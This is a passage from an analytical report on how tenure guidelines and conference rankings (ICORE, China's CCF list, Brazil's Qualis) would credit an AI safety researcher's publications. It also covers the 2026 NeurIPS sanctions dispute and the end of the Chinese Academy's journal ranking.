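American University's *Department of Computer Science Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) is the most accommodating of these documents. The department accepts evidence about both the individual paper, such as citations or expert testimony, and the venue, such as its acceptance rate. Candidates can include preprints and other unrefereed work and use citations to show its impact. They can also submit software, which would suit someone who builds tools for testing models. A candidate could submit all ten papers in the sample record, though the guidelines don't specify how much weight a preprint gets relative to a NeurIPS paper.

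The computing schools of four Australian universities go further in discouraging lists. In the *Joint Statement on Rankings in Computer Science* (2022), their Australian Computing Research Alliance asks evaluators to read a candidate's key publications and to recognise that some of the best research in emerging fields occasionally appears in peer-reviewed workshops. It also strongly discourages applicants for jobs and promotions from citing venue rankings. Of these documents, the statement gives the clearest support to papers like paper 7, but it is joint advice, and individual committees might not follow it.

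### Adding a venue after hiring in a new field

If Washington State hired a safety researcher, the department could add SaTML at the next revision of its list. It has made similar changes before, presumably because someone in the relevant field asked. It added a cryptography section in January 2024, and the 2026 list has a separate robotics section, which includes a robot learning conference that the earlier version lacked.

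The AI section had the same venues in April 2026 as in October 2021, and both versions list one European machine learning conference twice. TMLR, SaTML and COLM all started between those dates, so the section includes none of them. Nobody seems to have gone through it closely, which is understandable, because maintaining a list is dull work and most AI professors already have plenty of accepted places to publish.

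The person best placed to ask a department to accept safety conferences is often a new assistant professor who knows which ones are good. But that person is junior and stands to gain from the change, which weakens the request. Colleagues who don't know the field would have to take the newcomer's word for a conference's quality. Changing a tenure rule can also require approval from outside the department. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, an amendment needs a majority of the department's professors and the approval of the dean and the executive vice chancellor.

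Colleagues may also have good reasons to refuse. If every professor could add a favourite conference, outsiders would soon learn very little from the list, and Washington State's AI section is already long.

ELLIS makes it easier to request additions by providing a public form for proposing venues, but its list still omits AIES, SaTML, COLM and TMLR. The list links to the 2026 editions of several conferences, so neglect doesn't obviously explain the omissions. Perhaps nobody proposed these venues, or perhaps ELLIS rejected them.

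A department can also help a safety researcher without changing its list. Amato and colleagues recommend that tenure files openly describe the standards of the candidate's subfield, and a department could use that description to explain what a SaTML paper is worth. It would help to agree on this at hiring. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs already uses the hiring offer to settle how much of a newcomer's earlier time and funding will count towards tenure, and a department hiring in AI safety could also use the offer to name the venues it will accept.

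## The ICORE conference grades of Australasia, Italy and Spain

A department that doesn't want to maintain its own list can use ICORE's, which grades hundreds of computer science conferences from A* to C. Unlike CSRankings, which counts a conference fully or not at all, ICORE lets an evaluator give some credit to conferences below the top. This helps the sample professor very little, because only one of the four archival papers that CSRankings doesn't count appeared at a conference with an ICORE grade (AIES, graded C).

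### From CORE to ICORE

The Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia (CORE) started the ranking. According to *About the db*, an older CORE guide to the database, the database still holds a conference list from a 2010 Australian research assessment, but only for reference, because the Australian Research Council has stopped using it. CORE went on to review conferences itself. Two associations of Italian professors, GII and GRIN, and the Spanish computer science society, SCIE, had their own joint conference rating and shared data with CORE. The four bodies now run a single ranking, ICORE. CORE still has the most influence, with four of the seven voting seats, including the chair, on the management committee that ICORE lists.

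Evaluators in several countries use the grades. Huiberts saw members of European hiring committees look up conferences' grades. In *Core Rankings 2026*, a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean, Srinivas (2026) wrote that the grades also affect grant applications and the travel money that universities give young researchers. In the same discussion, Marcin Pilipczuk wrote that Poland converts the grades into points when it evaluates institutions, and that the points bring money. An undated table from the University of Lodz lists 200 points for a paper at an A* conference, 140 at an A conference, 70 at a B conference and 20 at a national conference.

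### What the grades mean

CORE defines the grades in words, without numerical thresholds:

| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A* | A flagship conference, a leading venue in its area |
| A | An excellent and highly respected conference |
| B | A good to very good conference, well regarded |
| C | A conference that meets basic standards of peer review |
| National or Regional | A conference run mainly in one country or a small group of countries, and not well known enough for a grade |

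ICORE sums up the top grade as "A* = A + flagship". An A* conference must be as good as an A conference and also lead its area, but it does not need more citations. ICORE says to treat a National/Regional conference as equivalent to a B or a C, but does not specify which.

The flagship rule gives committees some freedom to depart from the metrics. In 2021 the theory committee reviewed LICS, the main conference on logic in computer science. LICS accepted about 40% of submissions, which the committee called high for an A* conference, and ranked only tenth among theory venues on Google Scholar's h5-index (the h-index of the papers a venue published in the past five years). But CORE (2021) confirmed the A*, pointing to strong citation data, strong programme committees and the conference's standing in its community.

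IJCAR, a smaller conference on automated reasoning, fared worse in the same year and now has an A instead of an A*. It accepted about 45% of submissions, and its chairs varied in strength. Most of the AI committee thought it should lose its A*, and some doubted that it deserved even an A, according to CORE (2021).

### How a review works

ICORE reviews conferences in rounds about three years apart. For the latest round, ICORE accepted submissions from 1 May to 12 June 2025, and the new grades were out by late January 2026. Any suitably qualified academic can make a submission, which typically takes a couple of days' work. ICORE also names some conferences that it will review whether or not anyone asks.

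To enter the ICORE ranking, a conference must have taken place at least three times, with at least ten full research papers on each of the last three occasions. Its referees must review full papers, not abstracts, and its subject must be mainly computing. Both dblp and Scopus must hold at least five years of its papers. A conference less than five years old may get the tag "NEW" instead of a grade.

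The ten-paper minimum is much easier for a specialist venue to meet than CSRankings' rule that conferences in an area should be of similar size. For a new field, the requirement for five years of data is harder to meet than the ten-paper minimum.

The submitter then gathers data about the conference and the people who run it. CORE's published file for IJCAR, for instance, gives an h-index of 28 for each of two chairs, links to their Google Scholar profiles and describes how the conference chooses its chairs.

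One of ten area committees assesses the data, including citations, acceptance rates, the h-indices of the conference's strongest authors, the seniority of its programme committee, and whether leading researchers in the area publish there. In 2023 the committee for distributed computing gave a B to CLUSTER, a conference on computing clusters. According to CORE, the conference's citations were average for a B conference, and the h-indices of its strongest authors were below average for that grade. Its ten most active participants were well known, but only a minority of the area's experts had published there in the previous five years.

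Committees also compare a conference with others in its area, and the choice of comparison can decide the grade. In 2014 a committee provisionally moved FoSSaCS, a conference on the theory behind software, from C to B for lack of convincing conferences to compare it with. Someone then supplied two A-graded conferences, and FoSSaCS looked about as good as one and better than the other, so CORE (2014) raised it to A. CORE (2021) reviewed FCT, another theory conference, only as a comparator, but still lowered it from A to B.

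A new entrant doesn't have to start at the bottom. CORE (2017) added one conference directly at A, partly because of its strong h5-index.

When a review ends, ICORE posts the submission and a summary of the decision on the conference's page. If ICORE rejects a proposed conference, it doesn't list the conference or individually notify the people who proposed it.

### The 2026 round

ICORE identified 34 conferences for compulsory review in this round. Six did not send in a submission. ICORE lowered four of those six from A to B "based on limited data" and kept the other two at A.

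The four may have deserved a B anyway, but a couple of days' work by one volunteer might have prevented it. Authors who had published there had no control over whether anyone did that work. A young conference with few organisers, or one whose organisers don't care about rankings, seems especially likely to miss such a deadline.

### Grades for safety venues

*Search Official Conference Rankings (2026)*, a copy of the new grades on a conference-rankings website, gives A* to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has an A, and AIES has a C. FAccT, SaTML and COLM have no entries under their names.

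ICORE treats some other specialist conferences more favourably than CSRankings does, and a small or specialised conference can get a high grade. COLT and KDD both have an A*, and ICER, the small computing education conference that Guzdial wanted CSRankings to value, has an A.

Age is the most likely explanation for SaTML and COLM. The paper entries in Hugging Face's *colm 2025* indicate that COLM held its second meeting in October 2025, so it had met only once when submissions closed that June. SaTML started in 2023 and had met three times, but without five years of data it could at best have received the tag "NEW". ICORE may not apply this rule strictly, though, since CAIN, a conference on AI engineering that first met under that name in 2022, already has a B.

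FAccT's absence is more puzzling. Its ninth annual conference, in 2026, received 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before (FAccT, 2026). Perhaps nobody proposed it, or perhaps a committee decided that its subject wasn't mainly computing, since it also attracts lawyers and social scientists. ICORE does leave conferences unranked for that reason, including one on enterprise modelling that it labels "not primarily CS". Because ICORE doesn't list the proposals it rejects, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Safety isn't the only subject with a gap, since CoRL, a well-known conference on robot learning, is also unranked.

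AIES has only a C, the grade for conferences that meet basic standards. ETHICOMP, on the ethics of computing, also has a C, as do ICAIL and JURIX, both on law and computing. The grades alone can't show whether these conferences are weaker or whether data about leading computer scientists undervalue them because some of their authors and readers come from law or philosophy.

The sample record comes out as follows.

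| Paper | Venue | ICORE grade in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | A* |
| 4 | FAccT | None (no entry) |
| 5 | SaTML | None (no entry) |
| 6 | AIES | C |
| 7, 8 | NeurIPS and ICML workshops | None (a conference's grade doesn't cover its workshops) |
| 9 | arXiv | None (not a conference) |
| 10 | TMLR | None (CORE stopped grading journals in 2022) |

Three papers have the highest grade (A*), one has the lowest, and six have none. On the Polish scale, these three A* papers would be worth a total of 600 points before any division among authors. FAccT and SaTML would add a total of 140 points if both were graded B, or 280 if both were graded A.

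Paper 7, the heavily cited workshop paper, again gets no credit. ICORE's grade for a conference applies only to full papers in the main track, so NeurIPS's A* doesn't cover it. A workshop can earn its own grade (the Information Theory Workshop has a B), but only if it has refereed full papers that appear in Scopus, which rules out non-archival workshops.

### Downgrades in formal verification

The 2026 round went badly for formal verification, a fairly small field whose researchers use mathematical proof to show that programs and hardware behave as intended. ITP (Interactive Theorem Proving), a conference on software that helps people write proofs and checks every step, fell from A to B. Its series goes back to 1988, according to ITP 2026. CPP (Certified Programs and Proofs), the other specialist conference on the subject, entered the ranking for the first time with a B. FoSSaCS, which had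 risen from C to A in 2014, also fell to B.

Srinivas regards ITP and CPP as the leading venues for this kind of work and argues that a B is damaging because hiring committees in algorithms don't notice conferences with that grade. By Srinivas's count, at least seven conferences in logic and verification went from A to B and none went up. Two algorithms conferences rose to A*, though two minor ones fell to B. In the wider field, LICS and CAV kept their A* grades, but Srinivas points out that CAV, which covers automated verification, is not primarily a venue for interactive proofs.

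Assia Mahboubi, who shared ICORE's feedback on ITP in the Lean discussion, concluded that ICORE had judged the conference by the h-indices of authors and programme committee members, not by the perceived quality of the papers. The reviewing committee said that even the area's top people had lower h-indices than those in other subareas because the area was "somewhat closed". Srinivas disputed that it was closed, since people come to it from programming languages, automated verification and mathematics. Niels van der Weide noticed a similar test in the FoSSaCS decision, where an h-index of 25 was the mark of a top programme committee member.

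A single threshold works against fields that cite less. As a rule of thumb, a person's h-index grows with the square root of their total citations. If papers in one field receive half as many citations as papers in another, work that would earn a researcher an h-index of 25 in the field with more citations would earn about 18 in the other.

The committee's own explanation weakens its case, because if low h-indices are normal in the area, they are poor evidence that ITP has become a worse conference. The committee may have had other reasons, such as a change in who publishes there, but none appear in the Lean community's discussion.

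### Who judges the data

Researchers discussed the subject again at ETAPS 2026, a joint meeting of software conferences in Turin that includes FoSSaCS. *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community* (Gigante, 2026) describes a session where four panelists took questions about rankings.

Maurice ter Beek, one of the panelists, said that the committee that downgraded FoSSaCS had no member from their community. He had applied to join ICORE's committee but received no reply. Srinivas likewise counted three algorithms and complexity researchers among the theory committee's six members, and Pilipczuk counted four who worked in or near graph theory. Pilipczuk's agreement is somewhat more credible because he works on graph algorithms himself. But the membership changes between rounds, and the 2021 theory committee included Annabelle McIver, who works on program verification.

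Barbara König, of the FoSSaCS steering committee, blamed part of the downgrade on ICORE assessing FoSSaCS as both a theory conference and a software engineering conference, because h-indices are usually lower in theory research. The organisers want a new review at the earliest opportunity. They could make FoSSaCS a pure theory conference, but König wasn't sure that this was possible.

The audience complained most about transparency. ICORE publishes its criteria, the names of its committee members and the reasons for its decisions, which is how its critics came to read the remarks about h-indices. Those who felt that nobody knew how ICORE worked behind the scenes were therefore exaggerating, and people at the session noted that CSRankings has no committee at all. But ICORE doesn't make clear how much each indicator counts, so a conference can't work out in advance what would earn it an A.

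ICORE argues in its defence that the volunteers who write submissions and sit on committees balance expert judgement and objective data. The LICS decision supports this, because the committee knew that a 40% acceptance rate meant little for that conference. People who don't know a field will probably rely on misleading numbers that an expert could recognise, so the missing committee members look like a more serious problem than the use of h-indices.

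One audience member asked whether it was moral to lobby ICORE for one's own community if another community would lose as a result. The panel had no definite answer. The question applies most clearly to A*, which Srinivas describes as the top 7% of conferences in an area. Under a quota like that, one conference could move up only if another lost its place.

### CORE and DORA

In the Lean discussion, Nicolai Kraus objected more broadly that many universities have endorsed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which opposes the use of journal metrics to judge individual researchers, yet consult grades that depend partly on citations and h-indices. Srinivas replied that institutions do this indirectly, by looking only at CORE, which in turn looks at the h-index. CORE has at least taken up the subject, since the site menu on its *Links* page includes a page called "CORE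 and the DORA Principles".

A conference grade need not conflict with DORA when people use it to describe a conference, but it does when a committee uses it to judge one paper or one person. The Polish points do this indirectly, because a university gains or loses according to where its staff publish. Researchers in a field with few citations can also be disadvantaged twice, by their own low h-indices and by the low grade that their colleagues' low h-indices give the conference.

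The Australian computing schools that discourage applicants from citing venue rankings agree with DORA. The University of Sydney's *Australian Computing Research Alliance* (2022) states that such rankings do not measure an article's quality or impact. Yet academics from three of the alliance's universities (Sydney, Melbourne and New South Wales) sat on CORE's theory committee in 2021.

### Prospects for young safety conferences

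ITP's main handicap was that its researchers had low h-indices, because their field gathers few citations. This may not apply to safety, since a safety conference would probably go before the committee for AI, machine learning or cybersecurity, and machine learning papers tend to gather many citations. Theoretical work on misalignment could be an exception. Safety researchers may still have low h-indices because many of them are young and an h-index takes years to build up. Committees also look for senior people on the programme committee.

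Classification is a difficulty here too. SaTML could go to the committee for machine learning or the one for cybersecurity, and AIES and FAccT are partly about law and ethics. If a committee asks whether the leading researchers in the area publish at SaTML, the answer could well be yes for trustworthy machine learning, but most of the leading researchers in machine learning as a whole have never had a reason to submit there. A committee without a safety researcher might not see why the choice of area matters.

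A submission can address this by defining the area and proposing suitable conferences for comparison, as one for FoSSaCS did in 2014. Showing that well-known researchers already publish at the conference should also help.

If ICORE continues to grade conferences every three years, the next round will be in about 2028. SaTML will be just over five years old by then, but COLM will still be under five, so under a strict reading of the rules it could not be graded until about 2031, seven years after its first meeting. An assistant professor hired in 2024 would normally have had a tenure decision by then.

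## China's list of recommended conferences

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, publishes China's main list of computer science venues and can be even slower than ICORE to recognise a new conference. It gave ICLR no class until 2026, thirteen years after the conference began. Chinese universities base their own rules on the list, so an omission can affect someone's degree as well as their reputation.

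### The three classes

The federation divides computer science into areas, such as AI, security and human-computer interaction, and sorts the conferences and journals in each area into three classes. Class A contains the very few top venues, B contains well-known and important ones, and C contains others that researchers respect internationally. As in ICORE, a conference's class applies only to full papers in its main programme, not to workshop papers.

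The federation presents the list as recommended places to publish, and has said it is not meant to be the sole basis for evaluating research.

The China Computer Federation published editions of its catalogue of recommended international conferences and journals (*中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录*) in 2015, 2019 and 2022. It makes small corrections between editions. According to the federation's 2024 notice of name changes, its academic committee asked in May 2024 for news of venues that had changed their names. The committee received seven requests in eleven days, reviewed them, invited public comment and approved four. The notice has had more than 540,000 views, which suggests that people watch the list closely.

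### How universities use the classes

Peking University's list of important journals and conferences for its AI discipline (*北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*) includes every class A and class B venue in the latest edition of the federation's list, plus some journals the university adds, such as *NeuroImage* and *Cognitive Psychology*. Because the rule refers to the latest edition, the university's list changes automatically whenever the federation moves a conference. Class C venues don't qualify unless the university adds them separately.

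A Tsinghua University degree committee drew up the university's own list, *清华大学计算机学科群推荐学术会议和期刊列表* (2019), to accompany the research requirements for students, using scholars' opinions and publication statistics. The list has only two classes, A and B, and the committee encourages students to try for A first.

Other universities combine several lists. Beijing Jiaotong University's *北京交通大学“网络空间安全”一级学科推荐国际会议和期刊列表* (2025) sets out the grades for its cybersecurity discipline:

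| University's grade | Venues that qualify |
| --- | --- |
| A+ | CCF class A in security, computer architecture and networks |
| A | CCF class A in all other areas; top-zone journals in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ranking; Tsinghua's class A; some other journals |
| B | CCF class B; second-zone journals in the Academy's ranking; some others |

A safety researcher in this discipline would get an A+ for a paper at USENIX Security or NDSS but only an A for one at NeurIPS. This ranking makes sense for a cybersecurity degree, but it favors researchers who study attacks on AI models over those who study misalignment, because misalignment researchers have little to submit to a security conference.

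The classes also affect where people submit their work. China University of Petroleum (2025) gives its computing school a calendar of submission deadlines arranged by CCF class, so a student using it to plan sees a conference's class before its name.

Evidence about hiring and promotion is less direct, since these documents concern students or recommend venues in general. A faculty page at Northeastern University in Shenyang lists the class after each conference paper, as in "CCF B" after *RegionCache* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026). Professors probably include these labels because the people evaluating them care about the classes.

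### The 2026 edition

*CCF评级AI方向整理*, an unofficial copy of the new edition's classes for AI and human-computer interaction, shows ICLR entering class A and IJCAI, one of the oldest general AI conferences, falling from A to B. The federation's official AI page, *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术刊物*, was out of date in August 2026. It still listed IJCAI in class A and did not list ICLR.

The unofficial copy is very probably right. *RegionCache*, the paper with the "CCF B" label, appeared at IJCAI in 2026, and the conference tracker *IJCAI 2026* also lists the conference as CCF B. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a page of CCF-recommended conferences, listed ICLR under rank A by June. That month, Gigante reported that someone at the ETAPS session on rankings had mentioned that Chinese rankings had downgraded IJCAI.

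IJCAI still has ICORE's highest grade, A*, although China's list puts it in the second class. The same paper could therefore be graded higher in Sydney than in Beijing.

Both versions of the list have seven class A conferences in AI, with one added and one removed between them. This may be a coincidence, but if the federation limits the size of class A, a new conference can enter only by replacing an old one. The lower classes have more room for new conferences. Class C gained one on evolutionary computation and one on distributed AI (DAI), which only began in 2019. Class C also includes two of the federation's own conferences, one on processing Chinese and other languages and one on extended reality.

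None of the new classes for AI or human-computer interaction includes FAccT, AIES, SaTML or COLM. FAccT and AIES are older than DAI, so being new doesn't fully explain their absence. The possible explanations are the same as for FAccT's absence from ICORE.

None of the four safety venues is on the China Computer Federation's page for interdisciplinary and emerging subjects, the area of the list where FAccT would seem to fit. On that page, the web conference WWW has an A, while CogSci, a cognitive science meeting, and MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that CSRankings doesn't count by default, have a B. This page also seems to predate the revision, so the new edition could include one of the four safety venues.

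SaTML might instead be listed under security. The six class A conferences in that area are CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and two on cryptography, according to Beijing Jiaotong University. SaTML is not among them, and because it first met in 2023, after the previous edition of the list, only the 2026 revision could have put it in a lower security class.

### Thirteen years without ICLR

ICLR is a useful case because there was so little doubt about its standing. CSRankings and ICORE both place it level with NeurIPS and ICML. By September 2024, a second Chinese society, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, had already put ICLR in class A for machine learning, beside ICML and COLT, in its *中国人工智能学会推荐国际学术会议*.

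Under a rule like Peking University's, a doctoral student's NeurIPS paper counted as class A in 2023, but an equally good ICLR paper counted for nothing unless the university had added ICLR itself. A student with an ICLR paper could not resubmit it to NeurIPS, because ICLR papers are archival. Anyone who knew the rule therefore had a reason to avoid ICLR from the start, regardless of its referees and readers.

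The 2026 edition helps these people only if their university applies the new classes to old papers. "Latest edition" in Peking University's rule could mean the latest at the time of evaluation. Under that reading, a 2023 ICLR paper now counts as class A, while an IJCAI paper from the same year has dropped to B. A university could prevent such drops by using the higher of a paper's classes at publication and at evaluation.

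Machine learning researchers could tolerate the omission because they had NeurIPS and ICML. Omissions do more harm to researchers whose work fits better at a specialist venue such as SaTML. If the federation took as long to add SaTML as it did to add ICLR, SaTML would enter the list in 2036. It also has far fewer authors to object to the delay.

### The sample record

| Paper | Venue | Class before 2026 | Class in the 2026 edition |
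| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | NeurIPS, ICML | A | A |
| 3 | ICLR | None | A |
| 4 | FAccT | None | None in AI or human-computer interaction |
| 5 | SaTML | None | None in AI; not class A in security |
| 6 | AIES | None | None in AI or human-computer interaction |
| 7, 8 | NeurIPS and ICML workshops | None | None |
| 9 | arXiv | None | None |
| 10 | TMLR | None | None in AI |

The revision raises the professor's count of class A papers from two to three, the same three that CSRankings and Washington State University count. The professor's other papers get no credit. AIES, which ICORE ranks C, is not on the list. TMLR is also missing, although the federation, unlike ICORE, still grades journals and puts the similarly named *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in class A.

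Three class A papers may still be a strong record for someone three years into a job. The professor would have difficulty if a rule required class A papers in security, or if one of the three conferences lost its class A status, as NeurIPS nearly did in March 2026.

### The dispute over NeurIPS

On 23 March the foundation that runs NeurIPS published its handbook for the 2026 conference. As Caixin reported in *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions.

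The conference had previously refused papers only from organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the US often uses against militants and drug traffickers, according to Baptista of Reuters. The new handbook linked to a search tool that covered far more organisations, including dozens of Chinese entities such as the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

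The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March with a statement quoted in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (Zhan, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. The federation accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and asked all computer scientists in China to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it. It said it would remove NeurIPS from the list if the conference did not promptly correct its mistake.

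Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology, a much larger federation, stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Its *Statement* (2026) added that papers the conference accepted that year would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for the association's projects. However, the association would still recognise a paper's influence if one of China's national societies had evaluated the paper fairly.

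NeurIPS backed down later the same day. Its apology was still on the conference home page, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), months later. In it, the organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and wrote that they had never intended to go beyond what the law required. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes Specially Designated Nationals and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Institutions under other US sanctions may submit.

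The federation didn't carry out its threat, and the unofficial copy of the new edition still lists NeurIPS in class A. But The Wire China reported in April that the fallout had persisted and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing.

It's hard to say how much the threat of removal contributed to the reversal. The larger association's boycott came closer to the reversal, and researchers outside China were angry too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) describes how Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to referee for the conference despite having no connection to any institution on the list. If the organisers' account is accurate, they would presumably have fixed the link once someone pointed out the error.

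But the threat was serious, because other institutions use the federation's classes in their own rules. If NeurIPS had lost its class, Peking University would have stopped accepting it through the federation's list, and Beijing Jiaotong University would have had no CCF class on which to base a grade. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, and Chinese universities are prominent enough in AI research that a fall in their share would have been noticeable.

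Chinese researchers would have been harmed first. A student with a NeurIPS paper could have lost a class A publication because of an argument about American law, even though neither the paper nor its referees had changed. Safety researchers would have found it harder than most to adapt, since the specialist conferences in their field have no class on the list. The sample professor would have gone from three class A papers to two.

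The federation had a reasonable grievance, and a boycott is an ordinary way to press it. Using the list for this purpose is more troubling, because evaluators treat class A as a judgement about the quality of a conference's papers. They can't have much confidence in that judgement if the federation is also willing to withdraw the class over a conference's admission rules.

### The end of the Academy's journal list

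On 27 March, the day NeurIPS apologised, the National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer update or publish its journal ranking, the best known in China. Beijing Jiaotong University and many others had used the ranking to grade journals. Xu writes in *China's Journal Reclassification Reform* that the decision is permanent. Xu is deputy director of the Academy's research evaluation centre and sits on DORA's steering committee, so this is an insider's account and a sympathetic one.

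The table started in 2004 to correct how Chinese evaluators compared journals. They were using impact factors, which measure average citations per paper, without allowing for the fact that some disciplines cite much more than others. The library sorted journals into four zones based on their citations and influence within a discipline, and updated the table every year. It became the most influential benchmark of its kind in a system where journal metrics dominated recruitment, promotion and funding.

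This list also served national policy. For the final edition, in 2025, the library gave weight to a journal's contribution to Chinese research and to its share of high-quality papers by Chinese authors. It added more journals run from China and moved many of them up. Xu presents this as support for domestic publishing and a step away from impact factors. A journal could rise under these criteria without publishing better papers.

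Xu explains the closure as part of a wider reform that aims to end evaluation by "only papers, only journal rankings". Xu expects a new approach in which candidates would submit a few representative works for other researchers to assess. This would suit the sample professor, who could submit paper 7, the workshop paper with 150 citations, and ask a committee to read it. But the NeurIPS dispute suggests that venue could still matter, because the China Association for Science and Technology already asked for representative works and still ruled out a year of papers because of where they appeared.

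A replacement for the table was available before the Academy announced the closure. On 24 March, Xinrui Scholar published a ranking of 22,299 journals and 15 sets of computing conference proceedings, according to *2026新锐期刊分区表*, a summary of the ranking's changes in computer science. The new ranking kept the numbered zones, so a university could easily substitute it for the old table. Xu expects universities to use temporary benchmarks while they develop their own standards, and some may find the temporary ones good enough.

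Xinrui ranks some journals very differently from the federation. The *Journal of the ACM*, one of the most respected journals in theoretical computer science, is in class A on the federation's interdisciplinary list, but Xinrui put it in zone 3, one zone lower than in the Academy's last table. *AI & Society*, which publishes on the social effects of AI and is not on the federation's AI list, rose from zone 3 to zone 2. A researcher on AI safety in the broad sense might therefore do better under a journal ranking made for all disciplines than under one made by computer scientists.

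The end of the Academy's journal table will change little for most computer scientists, because much of their work appears at conferences, which the table never covered. The federation's list grades both journals and conferences, and a new edition came out in the year the Academy gave up its table. China's policy against judging by papers alone has so far ended a journal ranking, but the federation still sorts conferences into classes, and a computing student's degree may depend on them.

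## Brazil's Qualis and Finland's Publication Forum

Brazil uses venue grades to rate graduate programmes, and Finland uses them to help divide money among universities. These grades can differ sharply from those on the other lists. AIES, which has ICORE's lowest grade, had the second highest of Brazil's eight grades, while ICLR was still at Finland's basic level in May 2026.

### Grading the output of graduate programmes

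CAPES, an agency of Brazil's education ministry, evaluates the country's graduate programmes every four years. Qualis was its system for grading the venues where those programmes published, and in computing it covered conferences as well as journals. CAPES's *Relatório do Qualis Periódicos e Eventos Científicos* (2019) gives the usual reason, that conference papers matter as much to the field as journal articles. Slides from the Federal University of Uberlândia (UFU, 2022) count 15,787 conference papers and 10,080 journal articles, so a list of journals alone would have missed about 61% of the output.

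Grading conferences was one of five phases in the computing evaluation for 2017–2020, according to CAPES (2022). The others covered journals, numerical indicators, a qualitative assessment and the final evaluation. A conference's grade was therefore only one of the factors that could affect a programme's rating.

To get a grade, a conference had to be in computing, be recognised by a scientific body and have a representative programme committee. It also had to referee full papers, publish them in proceedings and register them in a digital library. Non-archival workshops fail the last two conditions.

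### How the h5-index favours large conferences

CAPES started from each conference's h5-index on Google Scholar, the largest number h such that h of its papers from the past five complete years have at least h citations each.

Suppose two conferences publish equally well-cited papers. At both, half the papers have at least 20 citations and a tenth have at least 100. The only difference is size:

| | Small conference | Large conference |
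| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in five years | 40 | 1,000 |
| Papers with at least 20 citations | 20 | 500 |
| Papers with at least 100 citations | 4 | 100 |
| h5-index | 20 | 100 |

The small conference could never score above 40, even if every paper were highly cited, because the index can't exceed the number of papers. A young conference has a similar disadvantage because it has held fewer meetings in the five years and its papers have had less time to gather citations.

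Brazil's thresholds limit the effect. CAPES derived them from the median h5-index of journals with the equivalent grade:

| Grade | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest h5-index | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

The small conference in the example gets an A3 and the large one an A1. But a conference needs only 35 for the top grade, so once it is large enough to reach that, extra size gives it no further advantage.

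### Adjustments by experts

CAPES then consulted the Brazilian Computer Society, whose committees for each subfield named a top 10, a top 20 and other relevant conferences. Conferences in the top 10 went up two grades, and those in the top 20 went up one. These upgrades couldn't raise a conference above A3, so only citations could earn an A1 or A2. A conference with no h5-index could get a B3 at best if the committees supported it, and got no grade if they didn't.

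CAPES also favoured the society's main events, rating those at least 20 years old A4 or better and those at least ten years old B1 or better.

The resulting list for 2017–2020, in CAPES's *Relatório da Comissão de Qualis Eventos*, has some odd grades. OOPSLA and ICFP, two leading conferences on programming languages, got a B3, the grade under the rules for a top conference without an h5-index. Both publish their papers in a journal, which probably explains why they had no index of their own. The workshops of CVPR, the major computer vision conference, also got a B3.

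KDD, the data mining conference, appears twice, as "KDD" with an A1 and as "SIGKDD" with a B4. Researchers had reported conference papers without a standard identifier for the event, so CAPES used software to match the names and asked programmes to check some of the results. A programme could presumably lose credit for an excellent paper if the conference was entered under the wrong version of its name.

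### Safety conferences on the Brazilian list

AIES has an A2. The experts' upgrades stopped at A3, so AIES must have reached A2 through citations, with an h5-index of at least 25, even though it first met in 2018 and the citation data covered papers only up to 2020. LICS, the logic conference, also has an A2, but ICORE gives LICS an A* and AIES a C, the opposite ends of its scale.

A likely reason for the difference is that Google Scholar counts a citation from a law journal the same as one from a computer science conference, whereas ICORE also looks for leading computer scientists among the authors. Brazil's formula is cruder but suits interdisciplinary work better in this case.

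FAccT is not on the list under its current name or its earlier one, FAT*. SaTML is too new to have been included. FAccT's absence is not evidence that CAPES had a low opinion of it, because the list covers only conferences where Brazilian programmes had published during the four years or that the Brazilian Computer Society had recommended. CAPES writes that it could have included many others if someone in a programme had published there.

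In Brazil, a single paper from a graduate programme could be enough to get a conference considered, whereas ICORE usually needs a volunteer to write a submission. *Formulário de Pontuação do Currículo Lattes/CNPq*, a form for scoring applicants at the Federal University of Goiás (UFG), links to a newer CAPES list of conference grades for 2021–2024, so FAccT or SaTML may have a grade there.

### From journals to articles

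In an October 2024 circular, CAPES told programmes that its next evaluation, for 2025–2028, would classify articles instead of the journals that published them. The editorial *O fim do Qualis Periódicos* ("The end of Qualis for journals", 2024) quotes the circular. CAPES published its last journal grades, for work from 2021–2024, in January 2026.

Slides published by UFPR (2025), the Federal University of Paraná, set out three procedures, which each discipline may combine as it likes:

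| Procedure | What determines an article's classification | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Citation indicators of the journal | A1 to A8 |
| 2 | The journal's indicators plus the article's own citations and other measures | A1 to A8 |
| 3 | Evaluators' reading of selected articles for conceptual advance, impact and relevance | A verbal rating |

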